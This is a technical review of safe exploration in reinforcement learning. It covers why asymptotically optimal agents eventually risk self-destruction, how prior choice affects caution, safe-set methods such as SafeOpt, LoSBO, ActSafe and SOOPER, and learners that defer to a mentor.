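Suppose the robot has completed the staircase plan exactly 20 times and will never complete it again. A second environment could behave exactly like the real one until the robot completes the plan for the 21st time, then give a reward of 1 forever. This environment is absurd but computable, because it is just the real environment with a counter added.

The robot never completes the plan a 21st time, so everything it observes is equally likely in both environments. It therefore behaves the same way in both, and its guarantee requires that behaviour to approach optimal in each. In the imagined environment, the robot is repeatedly a single step away from a value of 1, but by the No Heaven assumption its own value stays below 1 by some margin. Its value therefore never converges to the optimal value, which contradicts the guarantee. The same argument works for any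 number in place of 20, so the robot must carry out the plan infinitely often.

This assumes that the robot keeps coming within one step of finishing the plan, which Cohen and colleagues prove by induction on the plan's length. If the plan has one step, the robot is one step from finishing every morning at the top of the stairs. If the plan has two steps, the one-step result shows that the robot takes the first step infinitely often. Each time it does, it is one step from finishing, so it also takes the second step infinitely often. The same reasoning extends to plans of k steps.

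According to the Try Everything lemma, if a recognisable situation keeps recurring, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will carry out every computable plan from that situation, for any number of steps, infinitely many times.

The theorem follows quickly. If each attempt causes E with probability at least ε, the chance that E has still not happened after N separate attempts is at most

(1 − ε)^N.

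If ε is 1%, this probability is 37% after 100 attempts and 0.004% after 1,000. By the lemma, the number of attempts has no limit, so the probability goes to zero.

It matters that ε stays fixed. If the danger on the nth attempt were 1/(n + 1)², the robot's chance of surviving every attempt would be (1 − 1/4)(1 − 1/9)(1 − 1/16)…, which converges to 1/2. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because destruction becomes inaccessible in that case.

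### A Bayesian agent that stops exploring

One of the paper's authors wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, although it bothered him that he might be missing out on a lot. A Bayesian agent, which weighs each possibility by its probability, can reach the same decision by calculation.

Cohen and colleagues give an example with two actions. Action 0 always pays 0.5. Action 1 pays 0 before some unknown step i and 1 from that step on, if it ever starts paying. The agent believes there is a 1/2 chance that it never will, and gives each starting step i = 0, 1, 2, … a probability of

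1/(2(i + 1)(i + 2)),

that is, 1/4, 1/12, 1/24 and so on. Each reward counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, so the present step carries a tenth of the total weight.

An agent that always takes action 0 has a value of 0.5. Suppose it tries action 1 once, at step 0, and goes back to action 0 if that fails. There is a 1/4 chance that action 1 pays at once, and then the agent can go on receiving 1 for ever. Otherwise it loses one step and receives 0.5 after that. The value is

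0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5875,

so the agent should explore.

Now suppose the agent tries action 1 at step 100 and receives 0. This rules out every starting step up to 100, and the probability that action 1 will never pay rises to 102/103. Even if the agent assumes that another attempt would bring a value of 1 in all the remaining cases, the value of trying again is at most

(102/103) × 0.9 × 0.5 + (1/103) × 1 ≈ 0.455.

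This is less than 0.5, and because taking action 0 gives no information about action 1, it stays below 0.5 and the agent never explores again. By the same calculation, a failure at step 9 or later is enough to end exploration permanently.

If action 1 does start to give reward at step 200, the agent will get half the reward it could have had from then on, and it will never find out. The agent is not asymptotically optimal, even in the weak sense, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. But it estimates the chance of missing out this way at less than 1%. AIXI, an idealised Bayesian agent devised by Marcus Hutter, gives every computable environment some prior probability, and it can stop exploring for the same reason. Cohen and colleagues think stopping is reasonable, given what happens to agents that keep exploring.

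### Must an agent succeed in every possible world?

A commenter on Michael Cohen's forum post about the paper *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* objected that no sensible person would worry about the environment imagined in the proof. The guarantee covers universes in which the laws of physics change tomorrow, the commenter wrote, but in real life we know that they won't. Cohen replied that we are only fairly sure they won't, and that more realistic kinds of uncertainty still force us either to forgo knowledge or to destroy ourselves.

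The objection succeeds against the theorem as it stands. Nobody needs a robot that drives down the stairs a 21st time in case that leads to a very large reward, and a designer can drop the requirement that the agent do well in every environment. Cohen's reply is still right about the underlying conflict, because the two-door case needs only two environments, neither of them far-fetched. With two doors the learner may survive, but an agent that must do well in every environment of an enormous class is certain to be destroyed eventually, because it keeps trying things until one of them destroys it.

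Cohen and colleagues say their result applies to any agent that can't rule out any computable environment in advance. That is a little too broad, because AIXI rules out none of them and may still stop exploring. An agent can therefore treat every computable environment as possible without being doomed, as long as it isn't required to eventually perform optimally in all of them.

### Heaven, incapacity and infinite time

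The No Heaven assumption is mild. It fails only if the agent's rewards come ever closer to the maximum and stay there, which happens in few tasks. A designer could arrange this deliberately by giving the agent the maximum reward forever. If the agent recognised this, it could stop exploring, but that would amount to freezing its policy. Cohen and colleagues report that all the asymptotically optimal agents found so far try everything whether or not a heaven is accessible, so dropping the assumption would not make those agents safer.

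"Incapacitated" is more debatable, because the theorem doesn't establish that the agent has lost anything it needs. A gate at the top of the stairs can also make destruction inaccessible. Cohen and colleagues concede that a chess program isn't incapacitated by being unable to destroy itself, but they argue that an advanced agent in the real world would be, since almost any useful ability can be turned to self-destruction. They note that mental hospitals restrict even pens. Their argument is plausible for an agent that flies aircraft, but it is a judgement about the world and not part of the proof. If E is harm to other people, an operator would want it to become inaccessible.

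The theorem also concerns infinite time, with no date by which E must happen. Attempts can be very far apart, so the theorem alone implies almost nothing about a machine that will run for ten years. For example, an agent that tried a plan with a 1% risk at steps 1, 10, 100 and so on would make seven attempts in its first million steps and have a 93% chance of surviving them.

However, a guarantee with a deadline would make the danger come sooner. If the learner in the corridor must have a 40% chance of finding the good door within 100 steps, it must accept a 40% chance of dying within those 100 steps.

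It is also unclear whether the theorem describes anything engineers could build, since *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* proves that no such agent is computable. Cohen and colleagues therefore tested approximations of three such agents, including Inq, on a ten-by-ten grid. Each cell had a 20% chance of containing a trap that gave a reward of −30 forever. The nearest sources of reward were at least five moves from the start. Over 20 runs, the three agents explored until they fell into traps. They did worse than a policy that was given the locations of the traps and otherwise moved at random, and worse than Mentee, an agent Cohen and colleagues designed to leave exploration to a mentor. The grid was unusually dangerous, but the agents fell into its traps in a finite run and without any imagined heavens.

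### What a prior can rule out

A prior that rules out the right dangers can remove the conflict. Suppose the delivery robot knows that nothing good can come of driving down the stairs, and that it can undo any mistake on its own floor. Knowing about the stairs excludes the environment that the proof relies on, so the robot no longer has to keep testing them. Being able to undo its mistakes makes the rest of its world ergodic. Leike and Hutter note that in ergodic environments a Bayesian agent becomes strongly asymptotically optimal, provided it looks further and further ahead as time passes.

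Another commenter on Cohen's post suggested that designers should ask for Bayesian optimality and forget about asymptotic optimality. Cohen answered that almost every policy is Bayes-optimal under some prior. Requiring Bayesian optimality therefore does not determine how much an agent will explore, or how safely.

The two-door example shows how much the agent's choice depends on its prior. Suppose waiting in the corridor gives a reward of 0.5 per step, and the agent gives the left door a 51% chance of being the good one. Going through that door is worth 0.51 and waiting is worth 0.50, so the Bayes-optimal agent opens it at once, accepting a 49% chance of death for an expected gain of 0.01. An agent that suspects both doors might be fatal, and so gives each a 49% chance of being good, waits forever. Neither agent will see evidence that could correct its beliefs in time.

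### What a wrong prior costs

A wrong prior can make an agent too cautious. Leike and Hutter construct a "dogmatic prior" that makes a Bayesian agent follow an arbitrary policy π. The prior gives most of its weight to an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows π but gives zero reward forever once the agent deviates. As long as the agent follows π, this environment predicts the same observations as one without the punishment, so the agent never gets evidence against it.

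In their construction, the two have weights in the ratio 1 to ε. With ε = 0.1, the agent assigns a probability of 1/1.1, or 91%, to disobedience leading to hell, however long it runs. Departing from π is then worth at most 0.1/1.1, about 0.09. The agent will keep following π if it expects a reward above 0.1 from doing so, even when other actions would yield 1. In a task where it has to predict random-looking bits, such an agent can keep getting only one in three right, which is worse than guessing. It resembles the cautious controller that switched itself off, but the controller's uncertainty could fall once the temperature had drifted far enough, whereas the dogmatic agent departs from π only if it comes to expect almost no reward from following it.

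Leike and Hutter's remedy is to give the agent an extra exploration component. One such agent, BayesExp, meets the weak standard even with a dogmatic prior, but they acknowledge that to do so it has to take actions that, given its information, are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

A prior that is too bold does the opposite damage by making a trap look attractive. The agent corrects this error only after entering the trap, if at all. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) measures both kinds of damage in a simple choice task with traps. Its Bayesian agents put the chance of a risky world at either 99%, which was about right, or 1%, which was badly wrong. The paper compares them with an agent that plans for the worst case without estimating this chance. When the worlds were mostly risky, the worst-case agent matched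 the greedy Bayesian agent with the correct prior, and overall it did as well as the others or better. When the world was relatively safe, it had substantially higher regret than they did.

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, make the prior pessimistic on purpose. The true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent considers rewards as low as −L possible. Once it has learned to expect rewards near 1, it has little to gain from anything new and a great deal to lose. If an action has a probability p of bringing −L for ever, its value is at most

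1 − (L + 1)p.

The agent may act for itself only while its expected value is above −1. Otherwise, a trusted mentor acts in its place. With L = 999, the agent must therefore avoid any action that it thinks has a 0.2% or greater chance of leading to disaster.

This reverses the proof's reasoning, in which an untried plan was attractive because it might lead to heaven. This agent avoids such plans because they might lead to hell, and it never explores on its own initiative. Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that their agent can't tell good novelty from bad, so it also gives up harmless actions, including some that would outperform its mentors. Raising L makes the agent safer but increases this loss. They leave the question of whether any setting suits real tasks to experiments.

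Nobody has a general method for choosing a prior that makes an agent neither too fearful nor too bold. Cohen and colleagues end their paper with the example of children, who acquire their priors under supervision. Parents try to keep a child's surroundings nearly ergodic, so that the child may break an arm but not its neck. When supervision ends, the child should know enough to recognise which unknown things are too dangerous to try.

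## Exploring outward from a region known to be safe

A learner can sometimes explore safely without a detailed prior about what is dangerous. If it knows one safe input and knows that similar inputs have similar effects, it can try an input close to the safe one, learn from the result, and then try one slightly further away.

### Certifying the next step

Suppose a learner can set a dial x anywhere from 0 to 5, and f(x) measures how well a machine runs at that setting. Any setting where f(x) is below 0 damages the machine. The learner knows that f(0) = 1 and that f changes by at most 2 per unit of x, a limit called a Lipschitz constant, L.

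At a distance r from 0, f is at least 1 − 2r, so every input up to 0.5 is safe. The learner tries 0.5 and measures f(0.5) = 0.8. By the same reasoning, inputs up to 0.8/2 = 0.4 beyond 0.5 are also safe, which extends the safe set to 0.9.

Suppose f keeps falling by 1 per unit, so that it reaches 0 at x = 1.3. The reading at 0.9 is then 0.4 and certifies inputs up to 1.1. The next readings extend this to 1.2 and 1.25. Each step halves the remaining distance, so the learner can get arbitrarily close to 1.3 without crossing it. If it can determine f only to within 0.1, it has to subtract 0.1 from each reading before calculating the next step, and it stops at about 1.2.

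### SafeOpt

Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015) turned this reasoning into an algorithm called SafeOpt in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*. SafeOpt looks for the input with the highest f while keeping f at or above a safety threshold h in every trial. Because measurements are noisy, it models f with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions in which nearby inputs tend to have similar values. The model gives an estimate of f and a standard deviation for every input.

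SafeOpt needs a few inputs that are safe from the start, a value for L, and a bound B on the function's norm, a number that is larger for more irregular functions. Each round then has five steps:

1. For every input x, the learner calculates a lower bound l(x) and an upper bound u(x), a certain number of standard deviations either side of the estimate. That number depends on B and on δ, the failure probability the designer will accept.
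2. It adds an input x′ to the safe set if some x already in the set satisfies l(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h, where d is the distance between them.
3. It lists the expanders, the safe inputs that might enlarge the set if their true value is as high as the upper bound allows. For these, u(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h for some x′ outside the set.
4. It lists the maximisers, the safe inputs that could still be the best. For these, u(x) is at least as high as every lower bound in the safe set.
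5. It measures the expander or maximiser with the widest gap between u(x) and l(x).

The learner can stop once the widest of these gaps is no larger than a chosen accuracy ε. It then selects the safe input with the highest lower bound.

The expanders matter because a learner that only seeks high values may never measure the edge of its safe set. Sui and colleagues compared SafeOpt with such a learner, which sometimes got stuck at a local optimum because it ignored inputs with values just above the threshold. SafeOpt avoids this, but some of its expansion is wasted. In the dial example, the best setting the learner can reach is x = 0, where it started, so none of its measurements on the way to 1.3 led to a better setting. *Transductive Active Learning* (2024) criticises SafeOpt for expanding in every direction, even those it already knows to be suboptimal, and proposes a method that expands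 only where the optimum might still lie.

Sui and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every trial is safe and the learner's choice eventually comes within ε of the best value it can safely reach. Their bound on the number of trials grows slightly faster than 1/ε², so halving ε raises the bound by a little more than a factor of four.

### The far side of a gap

Suppose f is negative between 1.3 and 2, then rises to 3 at x = 4. SafeOpt will never try x = 4, even though f is three times as high there as at the best setting the learner has found.

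No certified step can jump a gap. To certify an input beyond the gap, the learner would need a reading high enough to cover the whole distance. That reading would also certify every input in between, including the harmful ones, which can't happen if L is correct. With two or more dials, there may be a safe route around the gap if the corridor of safe settings is wide enough.

Any other method with the same information would also fail. Another function could match f up to x = 1.3 and stay negative from there on, and by the indistinguishability argument no safe data would distinguish the two. Sui and colleagues therefore compare SafeOpt with the best input in the reachable set rather than the global optimum. The reachable set contains every input a learner could certify as safe by repeating the expansion with f known to within ε. *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) adopts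 a similar goal. To do better, the learner needs outside knowledge, such as a manufacturer's guarantee that x = 3 is safe, which would let it start a second safe set there.

### Where the smoothness bound comes from

The certificates are reliable only if L is at least as large as the fastest rate at which f can change. If f can change by 4 per unit and the learner assumes 2, it will try x = 0.5, where f could be as low as −1. But assuming a very large L can stop the learner from exploring. If the dial moves in clicks of 0.1 and the learner assumes L = 20, the reading at 0 certifies inputs only up to 0.05, which is less than one click, so the learner never moves.

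Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) point out in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* that the learner can't start by measuring L, because those measurements would already have to be safe. Slopes inside the safe set also don't limit the slopes outside it. L has to come from prior knowledge, such as the physics of how quickly a motor can heat up.

The norm bound B is harder to obtain. Fiedler and colleagues know of no way to derive a numerical value for it from realistic prior knowledge, except in trivial cases. They report that, as far as they know, every implementation of SafeOpt and its variants had used a rule of thumb for the confidence bounds, such as two, three or four standard deviations. To see whether this matters, they ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on one artificial function with each of three kinds of bound:

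| Confidence bounds | Runs with an unsafe trial |
|---|---|
| Two standard deviations | 2,862 |
| Calculated with a norm four times too small | 1,338 |
| Calculated with the correct norm | 0 |

The calculated bounds allowed a failure probability of 1%, or about 100 runs. The theorem's guarantee held when its assumptions were met, but the method often failed otherwise.

Fiedler and colleagues' remedy is to take the Gaussian process out of the safety calculation. Their algorithm, LoSBO, certifies x′ from a reading y at x if

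y − E − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h,

where E is the largest possible measurement error. If L and E are correct, no trial is ever unsafe, whereas SafeOpt promises this only with high probability. The Gaussian process still chooses which safe input to measure, so a poor model can waste trials but can't cause harm. They have no proof that LoSBO explores everything it could, though it did well in their simulations. *Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control* (2025) has since applied the approach to a safety-critical problem in the real world.

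Researchers disagree about how much this helps. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) concludes that methods like SafeOpt cannot currently ensure safety in practice while they rely on a norm bound. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) replies that L and E are unknown too, and that L is about as hard to estimate as the norm. Its own algorithm deliberately overestimates the norm from data and comes with a proof of safety. However, any such estimate has to assume something about the part of the function the learner hasn't visited.

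Some versions need no value for L. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) modified SafeOpt to certify inputs as safe using only the confidence bounds. This still requires an assumption about how smooth f is, because the bounds at untried inputs depend on the smoothness assumed in the Gaussian process.

### Why sudden thresholds are the worst case

Suppose the dial controls the motor with the fuse, so that f is 1 at every setting below 0.8 and −1 at 0.8 and above. A learner that assumes L = 2 certifies inputs up to 0.5, measures f = 1 there, and then certifies inputs up to 1. It tries a setting of 1 and blows the fuse. Its earlier measurements showed no sign of the drop, and the high reading at 0.5 allowed a longer next step than a lower reading would have.

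No finite L allows for a sudden jump in f, such as a blown fuse causes. If f instead fell from 1 to −1 over a distance of 0.01, the correct L would be 200. A learner using this value would need 160 steps of 0.005 to reach 0.8, because the same L applies across the dial and must be large enough for the steepest place. Fiedler and colleagues show that LoSBO can rely on a weaker assumption, that f falls by at most φ(d) over a distance d, where φ is a known function that increases continuously from φ(0) = 0. This assumption allows f to be infinitely steep at a point but still rules out jumps.

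Adapting to the smoothness of the data doesn't help either, because a flat response just below a threshold looks perfectly smooth. Outward exploration suits harm that builds up gradually, like heat or discomfort. For sudden harm, the learner needs prior knowledge of the threshold or a reading that changes gradually as the system approaches it, such as the temperature of the fuse wire.

### Being able to return

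In SafeOpt, a trial leaves the system as it was, so the learner can choose any input next. A robot moving through a building doesn't have this freedom, because each action determines where it can go afterwards, and there are some states it can't get out of.

If a drone can fly for 20 minutes and can land only at its base, it can safely explore up to 10 minutes away. A spot 12 minutes away may be calm and free of obstacles, but the drone couldn't get back from it.

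*Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems* (2024) restricts the learner to states that it can both reach and return from within a set number of steps, without leaving the states it has certified as safe. As in SafeOpt, the learner takes measurements near the edge of this region, where they might enlarge it. The paper proves that the learner finds the whole region it could safely explore, up to a chosen tolerance, in finite time. In 2015, Sui and colleagues had avoided the problem of returning from a state, noting that the method in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* had no convergence guarantee and that a feasible safe policy sometimes did not exist.

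### Safe sets of policies

The learner can also treat a whole policy as a single input, run it for one episode and reset the system afterwards. *ACTSAFE* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) does this for robots with continuous movements. A policy counts as safe if its expected total cost per episode, such as the number of collisions, is at most a limit d.

The ActSafe method starts from at least one safe policy and a set of models of the robot that are consistent with the data. To expand the safe set, it takes the highest safety cost that any of these models predicts for a safe policy and adds an allowance for how differently a new policy would behave. If the total is within the limit, ActSafe adds the new policy to the set. For a fixed number of episodes, the learner ignores reward and runs whichever safe policy leads to the situations where its models' predictions are most uncertain. It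 then switches to earning reward.

The theorem resembles SafeOpt's. With high probability, every episode's policy is within budget and the final policy is nearly the best in the reachable set. The bound on the number of exploratory episodes rises with the sixth power of their length, so doubling the length multiplies the bound by at least 64. The exact algorithm is hard to run in continuous spaces, which As and colleagues acknowledge, and they tested approximations.

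On two small tasks, swinging up a pendulum and balancing a pole on a cart, ActSafe used a Gaussian process and incurred no safety costs while learning. A version that ignored model uncertainty did incur costs. ActSafe's caution made its final reward lower than that of the less careful methods. On harder tasks, where simulated robots steered by camera images, it broke the constraints much less than earlier methods but still broke them sometimes. Training on these tasks also began with 200,000 steps of data collection in which safety violations were not penalized, because a neural network with random initial weights gives no basis for judging what is safe. That can be reasonable in a supervised setting, but the safe phase then depended on an earlier phase without the safety guarantee.

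A successor from the same group at ETH Zurich starts from a cautious policy instead. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, obtain this policy from a simulator or from existing data, and their method, SOOPER, switches to it whenever exploring becomes too risky. Before each action the learner checks whether

cost so far + worst-case cost of this action and then following the cautious policy < d.

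With a budget of 10 and a cost so far of 4, the learner may take an action whose predicted further cost is 5, but not one whose predicted further cost is 7. This check replaces the requirement that the learner be able to return to where it was. Instead, it must always have a way to continue that keeps the total cost within the budget.

SOOPER trains its exploring policy inside a learned model, where an episode ends as soon as the check would fail. The learner then receives only a pessimistic estimate of the reward the cautious policy would have collected from that point, which encourages it to find safe routes with more reward. SOOPER also collects reward while it explores, whereas ActSafe's reward can be arbitrarily poor in the exploratory phase. Wendl and colleagues prove that SOOPER's total regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes.

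SOOPER stayed within the cost budget throughout training on all five test tasks, in which the system behaved differently from the simulator that had produced the cautious policy. It was also trained on a real remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres. Over five repetitions, it stayed within budget and ended with about twice the cautious policy's reward.

These results are strong, but they show only that the average cost stayed within budget. In the simulations, Wendl and colleagues generally estimated each cost from 128 runs, so individual runs could exceed the limit. The open problems they list include limiting the probability of entering particular states and learning from one continuous run without resets. The proof also needs the bounds on smoothness and norm that Fiedler and colleagues question, and a cautious policy whose expected cost is no higher than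 the optimal policy's from any state. The version that Wendl and colleagues ran estimates its uncertainty from disagreement among neural networks, so the evidence for its safety comes from the experiments, not the theorem.

### Accepting a limited number of failures

A learner that has neither a safe starting point nor a smoothness bound can't avoid all failures, but it can limit them. *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) considers a set of machines, each with its own unknown probability of causing damage when used. The learner's task is to find and discard the unsafe ones.

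If any chance of damage counts as unsafe, the learner discards a machine the first time it causes damage. A machine with damage probability p lasts 1/p uses on average. Three unsafe machines with probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.01 would last about 2 + 10 + 100 = 112 uses in total, however long the learner continues. They would cause three incidents in total, and the learner would never discard a safe machine.

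Castellano, Bazerque and Mallada (2020) note in *Learning to be safe, in finite time* that finding the best machine requires a number of inferior trials that grows without limit, because the learner has to keep checking whether a slightly worse machine is really worse. But a single incident can be enough to show that a machine is unsafe. A bound on the number of incidents is of little use if the first one destroys the learner.

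Speed and accuracy conflict once the designer tolerates some damage. Suppose incidents are acceptable in up to 10% of uses. One incident is then not enough to show that a machine is unsafe, so the learner keeps a running score of how much better a 10% rate fits the record than a lower reference rate, and discards the machine when the score is high enough. With a reference rate of 5%, and at most a 5% chance of ever discarding a machine at or below that rate, a machine just over the limit lasts about 160 uses and causes about 16 incidents. Reducing the chance of a wrongful discard to 1% raises the number of uses to about 230. Keeping that chance at 5% but lowering the reference rate to 1% cuts the number to fewer than 30, but acceptable machines with rates between 1% and 10% are then unprotected.

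Castellano and colleagues extend the method to sequential problems, where damage may appear only several steps after the action that made it unavoidable. Their bound on the expected number of samples is proportional to this lag plus one. With 100 states, four actions and every possible transition at least 10% likely, the bound is about 48,000 samples for a lag of 1 and 240,000 for a lag of 9. They call the bound loose. It also assumes that the learner can test any action in any state on demand and continue after damage, which is more realistic for a simulator than for a robot.

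A walking robot cannot try every action separately, so *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) trains a neural network, the safety critic, to generalise from past failures. The critic estimates the probability that an action will lead to failure. Training raises this estimate for actions that the current policy favours but that are rare in the data. The learner proposes an action, checks the estimate and proposes another if the estimate is too high. If 100 proposals all fail this check, it takes the one with the lowest estimate.

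Each update is allowed to change the policy only slightly, because the critic learned from what the previous policy did. Bharadhwaj and colleagues prove that the probability of failure after each update is then at most the designer's limit, plus terms for sampling error and the size of the change, minus a term for the critic's pessimism. If the designer lowers the limit in proportion to 1/√t, total failures over T steps grow no faster than √T. Failures may continue indefinitely, unlike the incidents with Castellano's machines, but they become steadily rarer.

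In the original simulations, failures were up to 50% less frequent than with earlier methods. Some failures still occurred even when the limit was zero, mostly early in training, before the critic had learned to recognise danger. Bharadhwaj and colleagues had expected this, because a learner that finds out about danger only by failing must fail a few times to learn what is dangerous.

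## Learning about danger from a mentor, or declining to act

A learner that must not fail even once has to learn about danger from someone who already understands it, or decline to act when it knows too little. A mentor is a trusted person or program that can choose actions for the learner. In the two-door problem, a mentor who knows the building solves the problem with one demonstration.

The difficulty is deciding when to ask the mentor. A learner that always asks is as safe as its mentor, but it never does better than the mentor and takes up all of the mentor's time. If it stops asking too early, it has to guess whether an action is safe.

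### Mentee

Cohen and colleagues designed an agent called Mentee to leave exploration to a mentor. At each step it either takes the action it expects to bring the most reward or lets the mentor choose.

Mentee keeps two beliefs. One assigns a probability to every computable environment, and Mentee updates it after every step. The other assigns probabilities to the policies the mentor might be following, and Mentee updates it only when the mentor acts. Mentee uses both to calculate its expected information gain, which is the average amount its beliefs would change if it handed control to the mentor for the next m steps. For example, if eight combinations of environment and mentor policy are equally likely, Mentee has 3 bits left to learn, and if those m steps would rule out four of the combinations, the expected information gain is 1 bit.

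The probability of deferring at a given step is

β = Σₘ Σₖ 1/(m²(m + 1)) × min{1, (η/m)·V(m, k)},

where m runs over all lengths and k from 0 to m − 1. V(m, k) is the information Mentee expected from an m-step stretch starting k steps ago, and η is a constant that the designer chooses. The weights add up to 1, so β is never more than 1. Counting stretches that have already begun makes Mentee more likely to finish them. A mentor who leads a robot halfway down a corridor and then hands back control has not shown it what is at the end.

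With probability 1, Mentee's probability of deferring goes to zero and the value of its policy eventually at least matches the mentor's. The proof relies on Mentee's initial uncertainty being finite. If stretches of some fixed length kept offering a tenth of a bit of information, Mentee would complete them repeatedly and gain unlimited information, which is impossible. Once the mentor has almost nothing left to teach, Mentee can accurately predict the results of both the mentor's policy and its own, so it would notice if the mentor's were better. The guarantee about value also requires that Mentee not look further and further ahead as time passes.

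In the grid test described earlier, the mentor was the randomly moving policy that knew where the traps were. Mentee deferred to it in about 7% of steps and earned more than it did, because Mentee could go back to sources of reward that the mentor had only wandered past. Mentee's prior also helped, because it made an unvisited cell equally likely to be empty, a wall, a source of reward or a trap. Traps were so costly that Mentee had little reason to enter a cell the mentor hadn't crossed.

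With a less suitable prior, Mentee might have entered a trap while trying to earn reward. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge this and claim only that its exploration is safe. The performance guarantee doesn't rule out such a mistake either. Plaut and colleagues point out that the guarantee has the same gap as asymptotic optimality, because it compares the agent with its mentor only from the agent's current situation.

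### Pessimism about what nobody has tried

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) addresses this weakness by changing how the agent acts when it is on its own. The agent ranks its models of the world by probability and keeps the most probable ones until their total probability exceeds β (a different β from Mentee's). It then chooses the policy with the best worst case across those models.

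Suppose one model has a probability of 70% and predicts that an untried action will bring a reward of 1, while another has a probability of 30% and predicts 0. Both predict 0.5 for a familiar action. An agent that averages the two models expects 0.7 from the untried action and takes it. With β = 0.95, the agent considers both models and values the untried action at 0, the lower of the two predictions, so it takes the familiar one. With β = 0.5, it considers only the first model and takes the untried action.

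An agent this reluctant needs a mentor to show it anything new. To decide when to defer, it randomly draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor from its beliefs, then calculates how well that mentor would do in that world. It defers to the mentor if this value exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin. As with Mentee, it defers less and less over time, and its performance at least matches the mentor's in the limit.

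The safety theorem concerns events that have never happened. For any class of events up to a given complexity, designers can set β and the list of models so that, with probability as close to 1 as they like, the agent never causes such an event before the mentor does. The designers don't have to describe the event. But the theorem no longer covers an event once it has happened, so a single accident by the mentor removes the protection against that kind of accident. The exact agent is also impossible to compute in general.

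### Delegative reinforcement learning

Vanessa Kosoy's algorithm in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* infers whether an action is safe from what its mentor, called the advisor, might do. It starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing both the environment and the advisor's policy. The learner takes an action itself only if every remaining hypothesis gives the advisor some chance of taking that action in the current state. Otherwise, it delegates the choice to the advisor.

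Suppose one of two actions, a and b, earns a reward of 1 at every step and the other leads to a trap, but the learner doesn't know which is which. The advisor never enters traps. Each action is one the advisor would never take under one of the two hypotheses, so the learner can't take either and has to delegate. When the advisor takes a, the learner can rule out the hypothesis that a leads to a trap. After this single delegation, it can take a forever.

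Cohen and colleagues summarise the rule as repeating only what the mentor has already done in the same state. The actual rule is slightly more permissive, because a demonstration in one state can rule out hypotheses that were blocking an action in another.

In every state, the advisor must never take an action that destroys long-term value, and it must take a best long-term action with probability greater than some ε. It can otherwise perform very poorly. In a world without traps, an advisor that acts at random meets both conditions, and the learner ends up performing far better than its advisor. Mentee's guarantee does not require the mentor ever to choose the best action, but it is only a guarantee that Mentee will match the mentor.

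A very unlikely hypothesis could block a useful action for a long time, so the learner discards any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold η. This risks discarding the true hypothesis. With ten hypotheses and a threshold of 0.1%, the chance of ever doing so is at most 0.9%, averaged over which hypothesis is true. For N hypotheses, the expected number of delegations is at most of order ln N/(ηε), where ε is the advisor's probability of showing the best action, so an advisor that is half as likely to show it may have to help twice as often.

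With the best settings, the bound on total regret grows as the ¾ power of how far ahead the learner plans, and the bound on the number of delegations grows as the ¼ power. If the learner plans 10,000 times further ahead, the bound on delegations rises tenfold and the bound on average regret per step falls tenfold. These bounds assume finitely many states and actions, and a list of hypotheses that includes the true one.

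### How often a learner must ask

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) drop the list of hypotheses in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*. In each round, their learner sees an input, such as a patient's test results, and either acts or asks the mentor what to do. The payoff is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, so the product of the payoffs is the probability of surviving the whole run. The learner never observes the payoffs. Regret is the mentor's survival probability minus the learner's. Plaut and colleagues want both regret and the share of rounds with a question to approach zero as the run gets longer.

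Without help, the learner cannot reliably avoid catastrophe, for the same reason as in the two-door example. Limited help may not be enough, even from a mentor who never makes a mistake. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the number of questions the learner asks grows more slowly than the number of rounds, the worst-case probability of catastrophe approaches 1. This holds even when similar inputs call for actions of similar safety.

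The proof divides the inputs into many sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly dangerous, and learning which is safe in one section doesn't help in the others. With a million rounds, 10,000 sections and 1,000 questions to the mentor, the learner has to guess in at least 90% of the sections, so it takes the wrong action about 450,000 times. If the danger of a wrong action averages 1 in 40,000, the learner's chance of surviving is about 1 in 77,000.

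Success therefore requires the mentor's policy to be simple. The learner must know a class of policies that contains it, and the class must be one that a learner could master in the ordinary setting, where mistakes are harmless. (The technical condition is a finite Littlestone dimension, or a finite VC dimension with inputs that aren't too concentrated. Both dimensions measure how freely a class can combine different answers for different inputs.) The learner also needs what Plaut and colleagues call local generalization. For a mentor's policy π and payoff μ,

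|μ(x, π(x)) − μ(x, π(x′))| ≤ L‖x − x′‖.

If the learner uses the mentor's advice for x′ when the input is x, the added risk is at most L times the distance between x and x′.

The algorithm keeps a weighted list of candidate policies and lowers the weight of those that disagree with the mentor's answers. It occasionally asks the mentor at random to keep the weights accurate. It also asks whenever the mentor has not already given the action it is about to take as the answer for a similar enough input. The weights keep mistakes rare, and asking about unfamiliar inputs limits the size of each one.

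A simpler version for inputs on a line has bounds with explicit constants. Suppose the inputs lie between 0 and 1, the mentor switches from one action to another at some unknown point, and L = 1. Over a million rounds, the learner can keep its added probability of catastrophe below 1% by asking the mentor at most 100,000 questions, or one every ten rounds. Over 100 million rounds, it needs at most a million questions, or one every hundred rounds.

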